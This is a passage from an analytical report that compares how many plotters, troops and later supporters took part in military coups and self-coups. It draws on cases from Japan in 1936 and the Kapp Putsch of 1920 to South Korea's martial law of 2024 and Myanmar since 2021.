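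Talon said that the leaders had recruited young trainee soldiers and that "no significant segment of the army joined". He was probably right that few did, since the attempt collapsed the same day. But a president who has just survived a coup has reason to call his opponents few and gullible, as Hitler did in July 1944. International IDEA's *Government foils coup attempt amid election preparations* (2025) reports that the government received Nigerian air support and French intelligence assistance, so it is hard to say whether 30 or so plotters would have lost to the Beninese army alone.

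The number of people accused in the Nigerian plot grew as the investigation went on. The military at first described the 16 arrests as a disciplinary matter. Fourteen of the officers were from the army, one from the navy and one from the air force, according to Premium Times' *Nigerian military finally confirms coup plot to overthrow Tinubu's government*. By April 2026, 36 serving personnel were before a court martial, according to Legit.ng's *Defence HQ Takes Another Action Against 36 Personnel in Alleged Coup* (2026). The ICIR's *FG files 13-count treason charge against alleged coup plotters* reports that prosecutors had charged six more people in a civilian court, including a retired major general and a police inspector. That brought the number of accused to 42, up from 16, and others were still at large.

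Some of the 42 may be innocent, and investigators cleared other officers. Many Nigerians at first thought the government had invented the plot, according to Premium Times' *Coup Series Round-Up* (2026). Premium Times' *How Alleged Coup Leader's Hidden Motivation Led Him Into Arrest Trap* (2026) reports that the alleged leader, Colonel Mohammed Ma'aji, told investigators he had begun rallying support in 2023. He said this in custody, but if it is true, the plot lasted about two years before the arrests.

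Mali's case is even weaker evidence, because without trials the number of soldiers arrested shows only how many the government suspected. allAfrica's *Un an après les arrestations pour «tentative de coup d'État»* (2026) reports that the several dozen soldiers arrested in August 2025 had not yet stood trial a year later. A court had convicted only a French intelligence officer working at his country's embassy, and sentenced him to 20 years.

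In Niger, soldiers attacked the presidential palace and the main air base in the capital on 29 August 2026. State television showed dozens of captured soldiers, and AP (2026) reported dozens killed or arrested. SABC News' *Rebel soldiers attack Niger presidency and capital* reported that troops from three southwestern towns had joined in, but that it was unclear how many had entered the capital. Analysts quoted in Legit.ng's *Recent Nigerien Coup Attempt* disagreed about whether it was a coup attempt. One said it was more violent than any earlier mutiny, and another called it an effort to destabilise the regime.

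The presidential guard, which Tiani had used to take power three years earlier, defended him. A diplomatic source quoted in *Gunshots, Explosions Rock Presidential Palace, Airport in Failed Coup* (Ehigiator, 2026) said the guard had retaken the air base with Russian help. As in Benin, the rebels faced foreign forces as well as their own colleagues.

### The cases side by side

The table below covers the 14 coups with the most useful figures. A cell is blank where no source gives a figure.

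| Coup | Plotting core | Opening force | Size of army | Later joiners | Outcome | Source and reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1936 | About 20 | About 1,500 | | | Failed | Historians' counts, fairly good |
| Egypt, 1952 | 9 | | | | Succeeded | The movement's own lists, good for its leaders |
| Sudan, 1958 | | 4,000 | | | Succeeded | First, a round number |
| Turkey, 1960 | 38 | | | Most of the army accepted it | Succeeded | The ruling committee, good for rulers and rough for planners |
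| Congo, 1960 | | 200 | | | Succeeded | First, unchecked |
| Ghana, 1966 | 3 to 7 | 500 to 600 | 10,000 | One brigade | Succeeded | First, from memoirs and interviews, fair |
| Ghana, 1967 | At least 2 | About 120 | | | Failed | Often repeated, origin unclear |
| Dahomey, 1967 | | 60 | | | Succeeded | First, unchecked |
| Sierra Leone, 1968 | About 12 | | One battalion | | Succeeded | First, a rough estimate |
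| Libya, 1969 | 12 | About 70 | | | Succeeded | The ruling council, good for rulers; the 70 is rough |
| Chile, 1973 | At least 4 | | | | Succeeded | The junta's members, a minimum |
| USSR, 1991 | At least 8 | Several thousand | | | Failed | The committee's published list, a minimum |
| Turkey, 2016 | 38 | 8,651 | About 577,000 | | Failed | Prosecutors for the core, General Staff for the force |
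| Niger, 2023 | 10 on television | | | The army command | Succeeded | The broadcast, rough |

The successful coups had plotting cores of 3 to 38 people, and the failed ones had 2 to 38. The table omits two failures, Ethiopia in 1960 and Nigeria in 1966, because their figures are very incomplete. Ethiopia had two principal conspirators and two officials who joined them, and Nigeria had 13 officers at a briefing. Both counts are within the range for failures, but the July 1944 plot against Hitler, with about 200 planners, is far outside it.

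A typical core thus had between a handful and a few dozen members, which is roughly what one would expect given the risk of betrayal. With the 10 per cent chance of betrayal per person from the earlier example, a group of 38 would stay secret less than 2 per cent of the time. But several of the entries are minimums, and others describe the people who ruled afterwards, so the fit is only weak evidence that the risk of betrayal kept groups small.

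Opening forces vary much more. They range from 60 to 4,000 men in successful coups and from about 120 to 8,651 in failed ones. The largest failed coup had more than 140 times as many people as the smallest successful one. Chile would extend the upper end of the successful range, since its commanders could use entire armed services, but there is no reliable count of the people who acted in the first hours.

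The later joiners have no numerical range because nobody has published a count of the individuals. The entries are units and institutions, such as a brigade in Ghana and an army command in Niger. Turkey's two coups and the two palace-guard coups differ most in this column, which contains almost no figures.

Figures for army size are nearly as scarce. Only Ghana in 1966 and Turkey in 2016 have figures for both the opening force and the army. Kotoka's column was 5 or 6 per cent of Ghana's army and succeeded, while the Turkish force was 1.5 per cent and failed. To match Ghana's share, the Turkish plotters would have needed about 29,000 people. Two cases cannot show that the share matters more than the absolute number, especially since Ghana's plotters also had the support of the police.

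In these figures, the core groups of successful and failed coups do not differ clearly in size. The failed coups tended to start with larger forces, but that could be a result of how people counted them.

### How winners, prosecutors and reporters count

Suppose the coup in the invented army of 10,000 had succeeded. Its leaders would have written memoirs about the 12 people in the plotting core, perhaps leaving out any they had since quarrelled with. If it had failed, prosecutors could have charged the 40 people who knew the aim before the troops moved, and an official inquiry might have counted all 300 who acted in the first hours. The table could therefore list the same coup as 12 people or 300, depending on whether it succeeded. Differences in headcount between successful and failed coups partly reflect whether the count came from memoirs or official records.

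Memoirs can overstate or understate the number of conspirators. Afrifa's account of the Ghana coup limited the conspiracy to a very small group, which made the army's part look central. Harlley's account included more people because the new government had allies to reward. Pinochet claimed to have been part of the plot from its early stages, though he joined late. Memoirists also have little reason to mention colleagues who knew of a plot and did nothing.

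Prosecutors' lists include people who may never have known the plot's purpose, and leave out those who escaped or were never suspected. The lists also grow over time, as in Nigeria, so a figure published in the first week is usually lower than one published at the trial. Governments can use a low figure to present the army as loyal or a high one to justify a purge.

Journalists' figures are often rounded. The forces in First's book number 60, 200, 500, 600 and 4,000. A correspondent who saw a few lorries of soldiers and wrote "200" could easily have been wrong by half, and once the number is in print, later writers have no better one to use. First's two figures for the Ghana coup, which she studied most closely, differ by 100 men, or a fifth of the smaller figure.

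The small size of armies in the 1960s limits how far the lowest headcounts apply elsewhere. Togo's army had 250 men in January 1963, when President Olympio refused to take in 626 Togolese veterans of the French army. A group of these veterans killed him, and the army then installed a new government. Sixty soldiers would have been 24 per cent of that army but only 0.6 per cent of Ghana's. Sierra Leone's single battalion had one centre of power, a hillside barracks in the capital, so a dozen soldiers who controlled the barracks faced no other army unit.

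Foreign troops could also outnumber such armies, so it is hard to treat a coup's failure as proof that it had too few plotters. In Gabon in February 1964, young lieutenants overthrew President M'ba and held power for just under two days. France then assembled about 600 soldiers, more than twice as many as Togo's entire army had a year earlier, and restored him. France's information minister said that nobody could leave "a few machine-gun carriers" free to seize a presidential palace, and that France had intervened ten times under its defence agreements since 1960.

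## Headcounts from self-coups by sitting rulers

Historians, prosecutors and courts have named the people behind a few well-known self-coups, and their figures only partly support the idea that a self-coup needs fewer plotters than an ordinary coup. The idea seems reasonable because a president who wants to shut down his own legislature already commands the army and the police, and he can appoint the people who will pass on his orders. Colonel Kotoka, by contrast, needed a police commissioner and a reluctant brigade commander to remove Ghana's president in 1966.

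### What a ruler has at the start

An officer who joins an ordinary coup has to break his chain of command, but in a self-coup he can take part by obeying orders, and refusing looks like mutiny. A colonel whose president orders him to seal off a parliament may have a few minutes to decide whether the order is legal, with nobody to ask, and he could go to prison if he is wrong.

The two-officer game shows how much this helps the ruler. Suppose an officer would rather side with the legislature but thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that his colleague will obey the president. With the payoffs used earlier, obeying is worth 0.9 to him and refusing 0.2, so he obeys. Rebel officers have to create that expectation, often with a false broadcast, but a president has it from the start because soldiers normally obey presidents.

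A sitting ruler also has less to fear from informers. An informer can report an ordinary plot to the ruler, who can have the plotters arrested. If the ruler is the plotter, an informer can only go to the press, the opposition or the judges, and none of them has troops. In the Philippines, Senator Benigno Aquino described a secret martial law plan to the Senate on 13 September 1972. Ten days later President Ferdinand Marcos announced martial law, and Aquino was among the first people his soldiers arrested. In South Korea, opposition politicians warned from August 2024 that the government was preparing for martial law. The president's office denied it.

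The secrecy formula can represent this with a lower r. Suppose each of 12 people has a 10 per cent chance of talking, but only one leak in five reaches somebody able to stop the plan. The effective r is 2 per cent, and the plan survives 78 per cent of the time instead of 28. A ruler needs fewer plotters than a colonel but can also include more at the same risk, so the theory does not predict which group will be larger.

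A ruler still needs other people to cooperate. He needs commanders who obey, soldiers who will keep legislators out of their building, and judges who either accept the new arrangement or have nobody to enforce their rulings against it. Usually he also needs most of his own party. When he depends on several people at once, each has to be very reliable. If he needs six units and each commander independently has a 90 per cent chance of obeying, the chance that all six obey is only 53 per cent. At 98 per cent each, it is 89 per cent.

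### Self-coups in the datasets

Researchers who list self-coups and similar power grabs disagree even more about what to count than those who list ordinary coups. Goldsmith took cases from eight earlier datasets and accepted 147 events between 1950 and 2022. Another 90 candidates did not fully meet his criteria, so a slightly looser reading of "rapid" and "illegal" could raise the total by more than half.

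*Incumbent takeovers* (Baturo and Tolstrup 2023) uses a much wider category, which covers any expansion of power driven by the leader, in a democracy or a dictatorship, whether he closes parliament overnight or evades a term limit over several years. It counts 495 takeover events by 279 leaders in 132 countries between 1918 and 2019. Its examples include Viktor Orbán in Hungary and Xi Jinping in China, who gathered power over years without putting soldiers in the streets.

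In a doctoral thesis at the University of Essex, Zhu counts only attempts to stay in office longer than the rules allowed. He therefore dropped 229 of the 279 cases in Baturo and Tolstrup's dataset, because the leaders in those cases had increased their power without trying to extend their time in office. He added 33 cases of his own, for a total of 83 "autocoups" between 1945 and 2023, of which 64 succeeded.

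John Chin and Joseph Wright, who helped compile the Colpus dataset, wrote in Asia Times soon after South Korea's martial law that they had counted 46 self-coups by democratically elected leaders since 1945. More than four in five succeeded. Over half targeted the courts or the legislature, and about 40 per cent targeted elections or their winners. Only a quarter involved an emergency declaration like South Korea's, and about a fifth of the leaders suspended or annulled the constitution.

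| Source | Years | What it counts | Events | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldsmith | 1950–2022 | Rapid and illegal power grabs by sitting leaders | 147 | |
| Baturo and Tolstrup | 1918–2019 | Any expansion of power driven by the leader | 495 | |
| Zhu | 1945–2023 | Attempts to extend the leader's time in office | 83 | 77% |
| Chin and Wright | 1945–2024 | Self-coups by democratically elected leaders | 46 | Over 80% |

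Ordinary coups succeed about half the time, so sitting rulers appear to do much better than plotters who start from outside. Zhu gives plausible reasons for this. Rulers control state resources, influence the courts and security services, and can move gradually and present their actions as legal.

However, the gap is partly due to which cases the lists include. In 37 of Zhu's 83 cases, the leader changed the rules to allow his own re-election, including Fernando Henrique Cardoso of Brazil, who served a second term and then left office. Brazil's Congress had voted for the change in public. Such a case has no core group of plotters, and it needed hundreds of willing legislators. Chin and Wright leave out changes that the legislature and courts approve. But their data include at most nine failures, so coding a few cases differently would noticeably change their success rate.

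Success is also easier for a sitting ruler. Outside plotters have to remove a ruler and then hold the country for a week, while a president who has closed the legislature only has to stay in office. As with ordinary coups, the lists also leave out attempts that looked hopeless, because a president who expects the army to refuse can drop the idea without leaving a record.

Chin and Wright attribute most of the failures to defections among military and party elites. This fits the idea that a self-coup depends mostly on people outside its plotting core, but Chin and Wright do not publish the number of defectors in each case.

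Other researchers do not count self-coups as coups. The Center for Systemic Peace's *Coup Data Codebook* (2018) records auto-coups but lists them among events that are not coups. Writing in The Strategy Bridge, Rabinowitz criticised Singh for using a self-coup as a case study, in which Ghana's military ruler, Acheampong, purged middle-ranking officers and centralised power in 1975. She argues that nearly all autocrats do this. If every purge were a coup, the word would no longer be useful. Her objection also applies to headcounts, since dismissing a few officers is much less demanding for a dictator than overriding an elected parliament is for a president.

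### The Capitol attack of 6 January 2021

The Cline Center includes auto-coups in its list and defines them as cases in which the chief executive "uses illegal or extra-legal means" to assume extraordinary powers, take over other branches of government or make them powerless. The center's *It Was an Attempted Auto-Coup* (2022) applies the label to the storming of the US Capitol, when a crowd interrupted Congress as it certified Donald Trump's election defeat.

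Two days after the attack, the Center withheld judgment because the evidence did not yet show whether anyone had organised the assault or whether the attackers wanted to change who governed. By the end of the month, it had decided that some groups had planned for violence and meant to keep Trump in office. After a congressional committee took sworn testimony, the Center concluded that Trump himself was actively involved in trying to displace the legislature's authority. It now classes the event as both an attempted auto-coup and an attempted "dissident coup", its term for a coup begun by a small group of discontents.

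Scholars dispute the classification. The Cline Center acknowledges that some social scientists require the perpetrators to hold government posts, and Powell and Ben Hammou objected that the crowd supported the incumbent. Scholars who call it a self-coup point to different acts. Chin and Wright list Trump's pressure on local officials and on his vice-president, Mike Pence. Aurel Croissant, a political scientist at Heidelberg, told Michigan Public (2025) that the common feature with South Korea was the attempt to stop another branch of government from doing its constitutional work.

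The headcount depends heavily on whether it includes only the alleged core or everyone charged over the attack on the Capitol. The federal indictment of August 2023 accused Donald Trump of conspiring with six unnamed people, which would make a core of seven. Prosecutors charged more than 1,500 people over the attack, most of whom had no known contact with those seven. Trump denied wrongdoing, and prosecutors dropped the case against him after he won the 2024 election, so no jury decided whether the alleged core existed.

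### Louis-Napoléon, Marcos and Fujimori

The French constitution barred Louis-Napoléon Bonaparte, the elected president, from a second consecutive term. In July 1851 most of the National Assembly voted to change it, but they fell short of the required three quarters. On 2 December he dissolved the Assembly while troops occupied Paris. Historians usually put six people at the centre: the president, his half-brother Charles de Morny, his longtime follower Persigny, his secretary Mocquard, the war minister Saint-Arnaud and the Paris police prefect Maupas. A few aides also knew most of the plan.

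Saint-Arnaud and Maupas had held their posts for only about five weeks. A president can appoint a sympathetic war minister, while an outside plotter has to find one or do without. The other rulers did the same. Marcos reappointed Juan Ponce Enrile as defence secretary in January 1972, and Alberto Fujimori gave Peru's army a new commander a few months before his self-coup. President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea changed his defence minister three months before declaring martial law. Such an appointment takes one signature and looks like ordinary government, so it adds a powerful member to the core without the usual risk of approaching strangers.

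Outside the French core, General Magnan, who commanded the Paris garrison, had agreed to follow orders. By most accounts he had sounded out about 20 of his generals, who promised to obey without being told the date. So perhaps 30 people knew that something was coming. Before dawn the police arrested nearly 80 people, including 16 deputies. About 220 other deputies met in a town hall and voted to depose the president, and soldiers arrested them too. The police broke up a sitting of the High Court. On 4 December about 30,000 soldiers moved against barricades in Paris and killed several hundred people.

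The army made the difference. The 220 deputies outnumbered the plotting core by more than 35 to one and had the constitution behind them, but they had no soldiers, while the president had about 5,000 for every member of his core. Most of these men were obeying their usual officers, and few can have known on 1 December what they would be doing that week.

Marcos had a larger core of 13 people, including himself. The other 12 were nicknamed the "Rolex 12" because he was said to have given each of them a gold watch, though some accounts say the watches were Omegas. Ten of the 12 held commands in the armed forces or the constabulary, then the national police force. They included the chief of staff, the heads of the army, navy and air force, and the officers in charge of presidential security, intelligence and the Manila area. The other two were Enrile and a businessman, Eduardo Cojuangco.

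Thirteen is a rough count of the plotting core, because the list comes from later accounts and does not show when each man learned of the plan or whether he helped make it. Enrile recalled that Marcos had asked him to study the legal powers as early as 1969, nearly three years before most of the officers could have had a task. The list also leaves out government lawyers who helped with the documents. But the 13 could reach every armed service by giving orders, so they had little need to recruit anyone else.

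On the night of 22 September 1972, Marcos's soldiers began arresting people from a list of about 400, and they had detained roughly 100 by dawn. There is no reliable count of the soldiers who made the arrests. When legislators came to open their new session in January, they found the building locked. In March 1973 the Supreme Court voted six to four to dismiss a challenge to whether Marcos's new constitution was in force. If two of the six had voted the other way, he would not have won that ruling, though he might have ignored the court.

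Fujimori closed Peru's Congress on 5 April 1992. Accounts of the planning centre on him, his intelligence adviser Vladimiro Montesinos and the army commander, General Nicolás Hermoza. The heads of the other services and of the police backed the move at once, but it is less clear how long they had known. Soldiers and tanks surrounded Congress and the courts. I know of no reliable count of the troops. Fujimori's first vice-president, Máximo San Román, had not known of the plan. Members of the closed Congress swore him in as president, but the army ignored him. Polls showed that a large majority of Peruvians approved of the closure.

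Peru is the only one of these three countries where a court later judged the participants. In 2007 judges convicted ten of Fujimori's former ministers over the events of 1992. The ministers had mostly lent their authority after the army moved, so by this report's definitions they are closer to later joiners than to planners. Treating the court's list as the conspiracy would give a core of more than ten people and leave out General Hermoza.

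### Guatemala in 1993

President Jorge Serrano of Guatemala copied Fujimori a year later. On 25 May 1993 he suspended parts of the constitution and announced that he was dissolving Congress and the highest courts. Accounts usually name his vice-president, Gustavo Espina, and his interior minister, Francisco Perdomo, as the civilians closest to him. That would be a core of three, about the same as in Peru, though historians have documented it poorly. Soldiers and police surrounded the homes of leading opponents, and the army command went along with Serrano at first.

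The Constitutional Court, which had five full members, ruled that Serrano's decrees were void. The electoral tribunal refused to organise the vote he wanted for a new constituent assembly. Business leaders, trade unions and newspapers opposed him, and the United States suspended aid and threatened the country's trade privileges. The army then withdrew its support, and Serrano left office on 1 June, a week after the self-coup. When Espina tried to take his place, the court and Congress blocked him, and Congress chose the human rights ombudsman, Ramiro de León Carpio, as president.

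Fujimori's core group of plotters in Peru was no larger than Serrano's in Guatemala, and both presidents began with their armies' support. Serrano failed because people who had not helped plan his self-coup stopped cooperating. The five judges had no troops, but their ruling gave the generals a lawful reason to disobey him. Fujimori was also popular, unlike Serrano, so a similar ruling might have achieved little in Peru.

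### South Korea on 3 December 2024

South Korea's case is the best documented, because the self-coup failed within hours and prosecutors began investigating the same week. President Yoon had been deadlocked for two years with the opposition majority in the National Assembly. According to the timeline in *Making Sense of South Korea's Senseless Martial Law Declaration*, he declared martial law on television at about 10:30 pm, the Assembly voted just after 1 am to demand its repeal, and he announced at about 4:30 am that he would lift it.

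Prosecutors said Yoon made the plan mainly with his defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun. Kim worked with Noh Sang-won, a retired intelligence commander who held no post. The serving generals who headed the counter-intelligence, capital defence, special warfare and military intelligence commands also knew something in advance. The plotting core was seven people if it included all four generals, and three if they were only awaiting orders. Lieutenant General Kwak Jong-keun, the special warfare commander, testified that he learned of his targets two days beforehand. Yoon, Kim and the counter-intelligence commander had attended the same high school, which fits the emphasis on "partisan security networks" in GIGA (2025), a study from a German research institute.

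More people learned of the plan in the last few days and hours. Noh briefed several intelligence officers at a hamburger restaurant two days before the declaration. About three hours beforehand, Yoon and Kim summoned the national police chief and the head of the Seoul police and told them which places to control. Yoon then called 11 Cabinet members to his office. Several testified that he informed them of his decision without inviting discussion, and the courts found that he had notified nine others too late or not at all, according to KSL's *South Korea's top court overturns charges against ex-prime minister*. Around 20 people therefore knew before the broadcast, not counting Noh's officers.

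Several very senior officers were not among them. The army chief of staff, whom Yoon appointed martial law commander, testified that he learned of the declaration from the television broadcast. The plan bypassed both him and the chairman of the joint chiefs, though the regular chain of command ran through them.

According to the December 2024 indictment of Kim Yong-hyun, 1,605 soldiers and 3,144 police were mobilised, 4,749 people in all. The soldiers were about 0.3 per cent of South Korea's 500,000 troops, compared with 1.5 per cent of Turkey's troops in the failed coup of 2016. Yoon said he had used fewer than 300 soldiers. He had reason to give a low figure, since his defence was that he only meant to warn the nation. Part of the difference arises because prosecutors counted everyone mobilised for any target, including the National Election Commission.

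The people who refused or stalled were in the middle of the chain of command. A colonel at the capital defence command testified that he held up the special forces' helicopters for about 40 minutes because nobody would tell him the purpose of their flight. They landed shortly before midnight, and soldiers broke into the Assembly building about half an hour before the vote, so the delay may have been decisive. Another colonel in the same command, Cho Sung-hyun, testified that he was ordered to drag lawmakers out and told the troops following behind to wait before crossing a bridge. Hong Jang-won, deputy head of the intelligence service, testified that Yoon told him by phone to round people up. Hong wrote down part of a list of names but did not act on it.

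Kwak testified that Yoon ordered him to break down the doors and bring the lawmakers out, and that he did not pass the order on. Yoon denies giving the order. An article carried by ArcaMax describes soldiers as reluctant to attack the crowds outside. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it attributed the Assembly's quick vote to citizens' resistance and to soldiers and police who carried out their duties half-heartedly.

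Of the 4,749 people sent, most went where they were told, and only a few are on record as refusing an order. Nobody has counted the soldiers who arrived but did very little. The invented army's categories don't fit these soldiers well, because they belonged to the opening force but then behaved like people giving only passive acceptance.

Of the National Assembly's 300 members, 190 were present, and all of them voted to end martial law. Chin and Wright report that 18 of them came from Yoon's own party, which had 108 members. The constitution requires a majority of the full membership, or 151 votes, so the 172 who voted from outside his party could have carried the motion alone. To block it, the troops would have had to keep out at least 42 of the 192 members from outside his party, or at least 60 members in total if the 18 also supported the motion. The arrest list that Hong described had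 about a dozen names, and some were not legislators. Arresting everyone on it would not have stopped the vote unless soldiers also closed the building.

Chin and Wright say that party leaders united against Yoon, and call it very unusual that he apparently acted without the support of his own party's leaders. His party's leader did oppose him that night, but 90 of its 108 legislators did not vote, some because they could not get in and others because they stayed at party headquarters. If the opposition had held 140 seats instead of 192, repeal would have needed at least 11 votes from Yoon's party, and the 18 legislators who came would have decided the outcome.

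On 19 February 2026 the Seoul Central District Court sentenced Yoon to life imprisonment for leading an insurrection. Verfassungsblog's *The Price of Constitutional Subversion* (2026) explains that the decisive act for the judges was sending the army to the Assembly with the intent to stop it from functioning. They did not treat the unlawful declaration of martial law as an insurrection in itself. The court also sentenced Kim Yong-hyun to 30 years. It convicted four of the six others tried with them, including the two police chiefs, and acquitted two. The main commanders faced separate trials.

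Yoon has appealed his life sentence, and prosecutors have again asked for the death penalty. The appeal court is due to rule on 26 January 2027, according to UA.News' *Former South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol appeals life sentence*. By December 2026 only one of his convictions was final. In July the Supreme Court upheld his seven-year sentence for violating Cabinet members' right to deliberate, falsifying the proclamation and using his security service to resist arrest, according to ABC News' *S. Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026). He is also appealing a 30-year sentence over military drone flights towards Pyongyang in October 2024.

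The headcount is still unsettled, partly because the courts have not finally decided whether the prime minister, Han Duck-soo, took part. Prosecutors said he had proposed the Cabinet meeting to make martial law look legitimate. A trial court sentenced him to 23 years in January 2026 for taking an active part in the insurrection, and the Seoul High Court cut this to 15 in May. On 19 November the Supreme Court overturned the conviction and sent the case back (Anews, *South Korea's top court overturns ex-Premier Han's 15-year prison sentence*, 2026). The judges ruled nine to three that prosecutors had not proved that he meant to help or that he knew of the plan beforehand.

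Korea JoongAng Daily's *Top court partially reverses ruling in former prime minister's martial law case* adds that the majority thought the meeting could not have constrained Yoon, who went on television as soon as he had a quorum. But the court found that some of Han's conduct after the declaration could support the charge. In this report's terms, the High Court had placed him among those who helped prepare the self-coup, while the Supreme Court's reasoning about the same events makes him at most a later joiner.

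### Whether the cores are smaller

| Self-coup | Plotting core | Others told beforehand | Opening force | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, 1851 | About 6 | About 20 generals, in general terms | About 30,000 by the third day | Succeeded |
| Philippines, 1972 | About 13 | Some government lawyers | | Succeeded |
| Peru, 1992 | At least 3 | Service chiefs, timing unclear | | Succeeded |
| Guatemala, 1993 | About 3, poorly documented | | | Failed |
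| South Korea, 2024 | 3 to 7 | At least 12 | 4,749 | Failed |

The self-coup cores range from about 3 to 13 people, and those of the military coups in the earlier table from 2 to 38. The median core is 6 people for the three successful self-coups and 10 for the seven successful military coups with a figure. This is only weak evidence that self-coups have smaller cores, because a different count for one of the three cases can change the median. If the two other service chiefs, the police chief and the ministers of defence and the interior all helped to plan Peru's self-coup, its core would be 8 and the median would rise to 8.

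These five cases are also famous, and historians may remember self-coups with a few vivid plotters better than those that a whole party leadership planned. Chin and Wright remark that Yoon was unusual in acting without his party, which suggests that other elected leaders often have their party's support beforehand. If they confide in party leaders as well as generals, the typical core of plotters could be larger than in these five cases.

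There is better evidence that self-coups differed in who the plotters were. Nearly everyone in the French, Filipino and Korean cores already held a post that let him command troops or police, or had the ruler's personal trust. None of the three rulers had to win over an opposing army or find a dozen captains to reach its soldiers. A group of six that included a war minister and a police prefect could move 30,000 men, while Ghana's plotters, with a colonel, a major and a police commissioner, moved about 600 soldiers on the first night.

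Self-coups did not involve fewer people overall. In both self-coups with a figure for the opening force, that force was larger than in any of the successful military coups. The rulers had less persuading to do, because soldiers and police came when ordered, but they still needed them to follow orders after they arrived. In Seoul the order reached thousands of people within two hours, but a few officers who asked what it was for helped to defeat it.

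## The units and officials needed after the first day

Yoon's self-coup collapsed before he had to govern under it. If a coup survives its first night, its leaders must pay an army, keep the trains running and get officials to carry out their decrees. Germany's Kapp Putsch of March 1920 failed at this stage. Its leaders took Berlin with 5,000 men and met no military resistance, but gave up four days later.

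### The Kapp Putsch

The Treaty of Versailles limited Germany's army to 100,000 men. On 29 February 1920, according to German History in Documents and Images, the defence minister, Gustav Noske, ordered a naval brigade led by Hermann Ehrhardt to disband. The brigade was one of the Freikorps, volunteer units made up largely of former soldiers. General Walther von Lüttwitz, who commanded the troops around Berlin, rejected the order and joined forces with Wolfgang Kapp, an East Prussian official who had long wanted to overthrow the republic.

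The core group of plotters was about as small as in other coups. Conrad (2020), in *Vor 100 Jahren probten Rechtsextremisten den Staatsstreich in Berlin*, names five leading figures, including Kapp, Lüttwitz and Ehrhardt. Schneider (2021), in *Der Generalstreik gegen den Kapp-Lüttwitz-Putsch im März 1920*, names four. Schneider's four include General Hans von Seeckt, whom Conrad mentions only as an officer who would not defend the government.

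Lüttwitz sent the brigade towards Berlin on the night of 12 March. Brecht (1966), a Chancellery official who was there that night, recalls in his memoir *Arnold Brecht on the Kapp Putsch in 1920* that Noske asked his generals to fight and all but one advised against it. Seeckt's reason was that the army did not shoot at the army. The security police also refused to help, and Conrad reports that the plotters had made sure of the police's neutrality beforehand. Most of the ministers fled about ten minutes before the rebels reached the Chancellery.

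Until Kapp declared himself chancellor, the 5,000 men had needed only passive acceptance from other armed men. After that, he needed people to work for him. A man accompanied by two soldiers with hand grenades asked Brecht whether he would work for Kapp. Brecht replied that he had sworn to uphold the constitution, and left with the Chancellery's official stamps in his overcoat so that Kapp's decrees would lack authority. According to the encyclopedia entry *Kapp Putsch*, the rebels took three days to find someone to type their manifesto.

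The Social Democratic ministers had called a general strike as they fled, and the main trade unions backed it that afternoon. By Monday 15 March it had spread across the country, and Schneider puts the number of strikers at 12 million, or 2,400 for every man in Ehrhardt's brigade. Trains, trams, the post and telephones stopped, and factories and government offices closed. Kapp offered the unions a share in his government. When they refused, he threatened to have strike leaders and pickets shot, and soldiers fired on strikers in several places.

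Kapp could not pay those soldiers either, because the Reichsbank, Germany's central bank, refused to release the money. He told Ehrhardt to take it from the treasury, but Ehrhardt said he was an officer and not a bank robber. On 17 March Kapp gave up. Lüttwitz tried to carry on without him, but his fellow commanders withdrew their support.

The putsch failed even though its soldiers remained disciplined and willing to shoot. On 18 March, after the government it had installed had fallen, the brigade fired its machine guns at a jeering crowd as it marched out of the government quarter, killing 12 people.

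Accounts differ on whose refusal mattered most. Brecht, who was one of the loyal officials, gives equal weight to the shallowness of the venture, the workers' resistance and the loyalty of most senior ministry officials. Schneider, who used to run the archive of a foundation close to the Social Democrats, gives the unions most of the credit. The strike and the officials' refusals happened in the same five days, so this case alone cannot separate their effects. Many officials in the eastern provinces, however, went over to Kapp, and Prussia later removed 94 senior administrators who had been willing to follow him, 88 of them heads of rural districts.

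Brecht also thought legality mattered. In 1920 the officials could refuse Kapp out of loyalty to the constitutional president. In 1932 and 1933 the president himself appointed Franz von Papen and then Adolf Hitler as chancellor, so the same loyalty was a reason to obey them.

### Myanmar since 2021

Myanmar's generals faced a similar revolt by state employees and stayed in power. On 1 February 2021 the army arrested the elected leader, Aung San Suu Kyi. Its commander, Min Aung Hlaing, took over. Doctors began a strike within days, and teachers, railway workers, bank clerks and ministry staff followed. By opposition estimates, roughly 300,000 to 400,000 of about a million state employees joined the strike. A teachers' federation official told Reuters that by May the junta had suspended more than 125,000 schoolteachers, about 29 per cent of the total. Private banks closed most of their branches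 for weeks because their staff stayed away.

Unlike Kapp, the generals had the whole army, the police and money. They were the army's commanders, and the 2008 constitution gave the army control of the ministry in charge of the police, so there was no other national force to win over. They installed their own central bank governor on the first day and arrested a deputy governor, and natural gas exports kept earning foreign currency.

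They also used far more violence. Security forces killed more than 700 people in the first ten weeks, according to a Burmese prisoners' rights group. They evicted striking railway workers from state housing and replaced some of the strikers. Schools and hospitals deteriorated badly, but a junta can survive that for years as long as it keeps paying the army.

But the generals have not kept the whole country. Protesters formed armed groups, some of which allied with ethnic armies that had fought the state for decades. A BBC study in December 2024 found that the army fully controlled only 21 per cent of the territory, while its opponents held 42 per cent and the two sides contested the rest. The army had kept the largest cities and the capital, and it recaptured several towns in 2025. It then held elections in stages in December 2025 and January 2026, with voting in 265 of the 330 townships.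 The authorities had dissolved Suu Kyi's party, and the army's own party won. The war has continued into 2026, and the same generals dominate the government.

### How many people it takes to hold a country

In *Coup-Proofing* (1999), James Quinlivan of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, estimates how many armed people a ruler needs after the first day by counting members of the security forces per 1,000 inhabitants. An orderly population may need only about 2, the rate of uniformed police in the United States. A population on which the forces have to impose order, as in Northern Ireland during its conflict, may need as many as 20.

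He used these ratios to ask whether a ruler could rely solely on people bound to him by family, tribe or religion. President Hafez al-Asad belonged to Syria's Alawite religious minority, which made up 12 per cent of the population. About 11.4 per cent of Syrians were men aged 20 to 39, so if every Alawite man of that age had joined the security forces, they would have had 13.7 members per 1,000 inhabitants. Including men in their forties raises the figure to 18.4. A minority of that size could just about police the country alone, but hardly any of its men of those ages would be left for other work.

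A ruler has far too few relatives to fill his forces. Saddam Hussein's tribe was about 0.1 per cent of Iraq's population, which by the same method gives roughly 0.14 men per 1,000 Iraqis, a fourteenth of what even a calm country needs. A single army division of 10,000 younger soldiers would require a community of more than 70,000, even if every man of the right age enlisted. Rulers therefore put relatives in the few posts from which someone could launch a coup and recruit the rest of their forces more widely.

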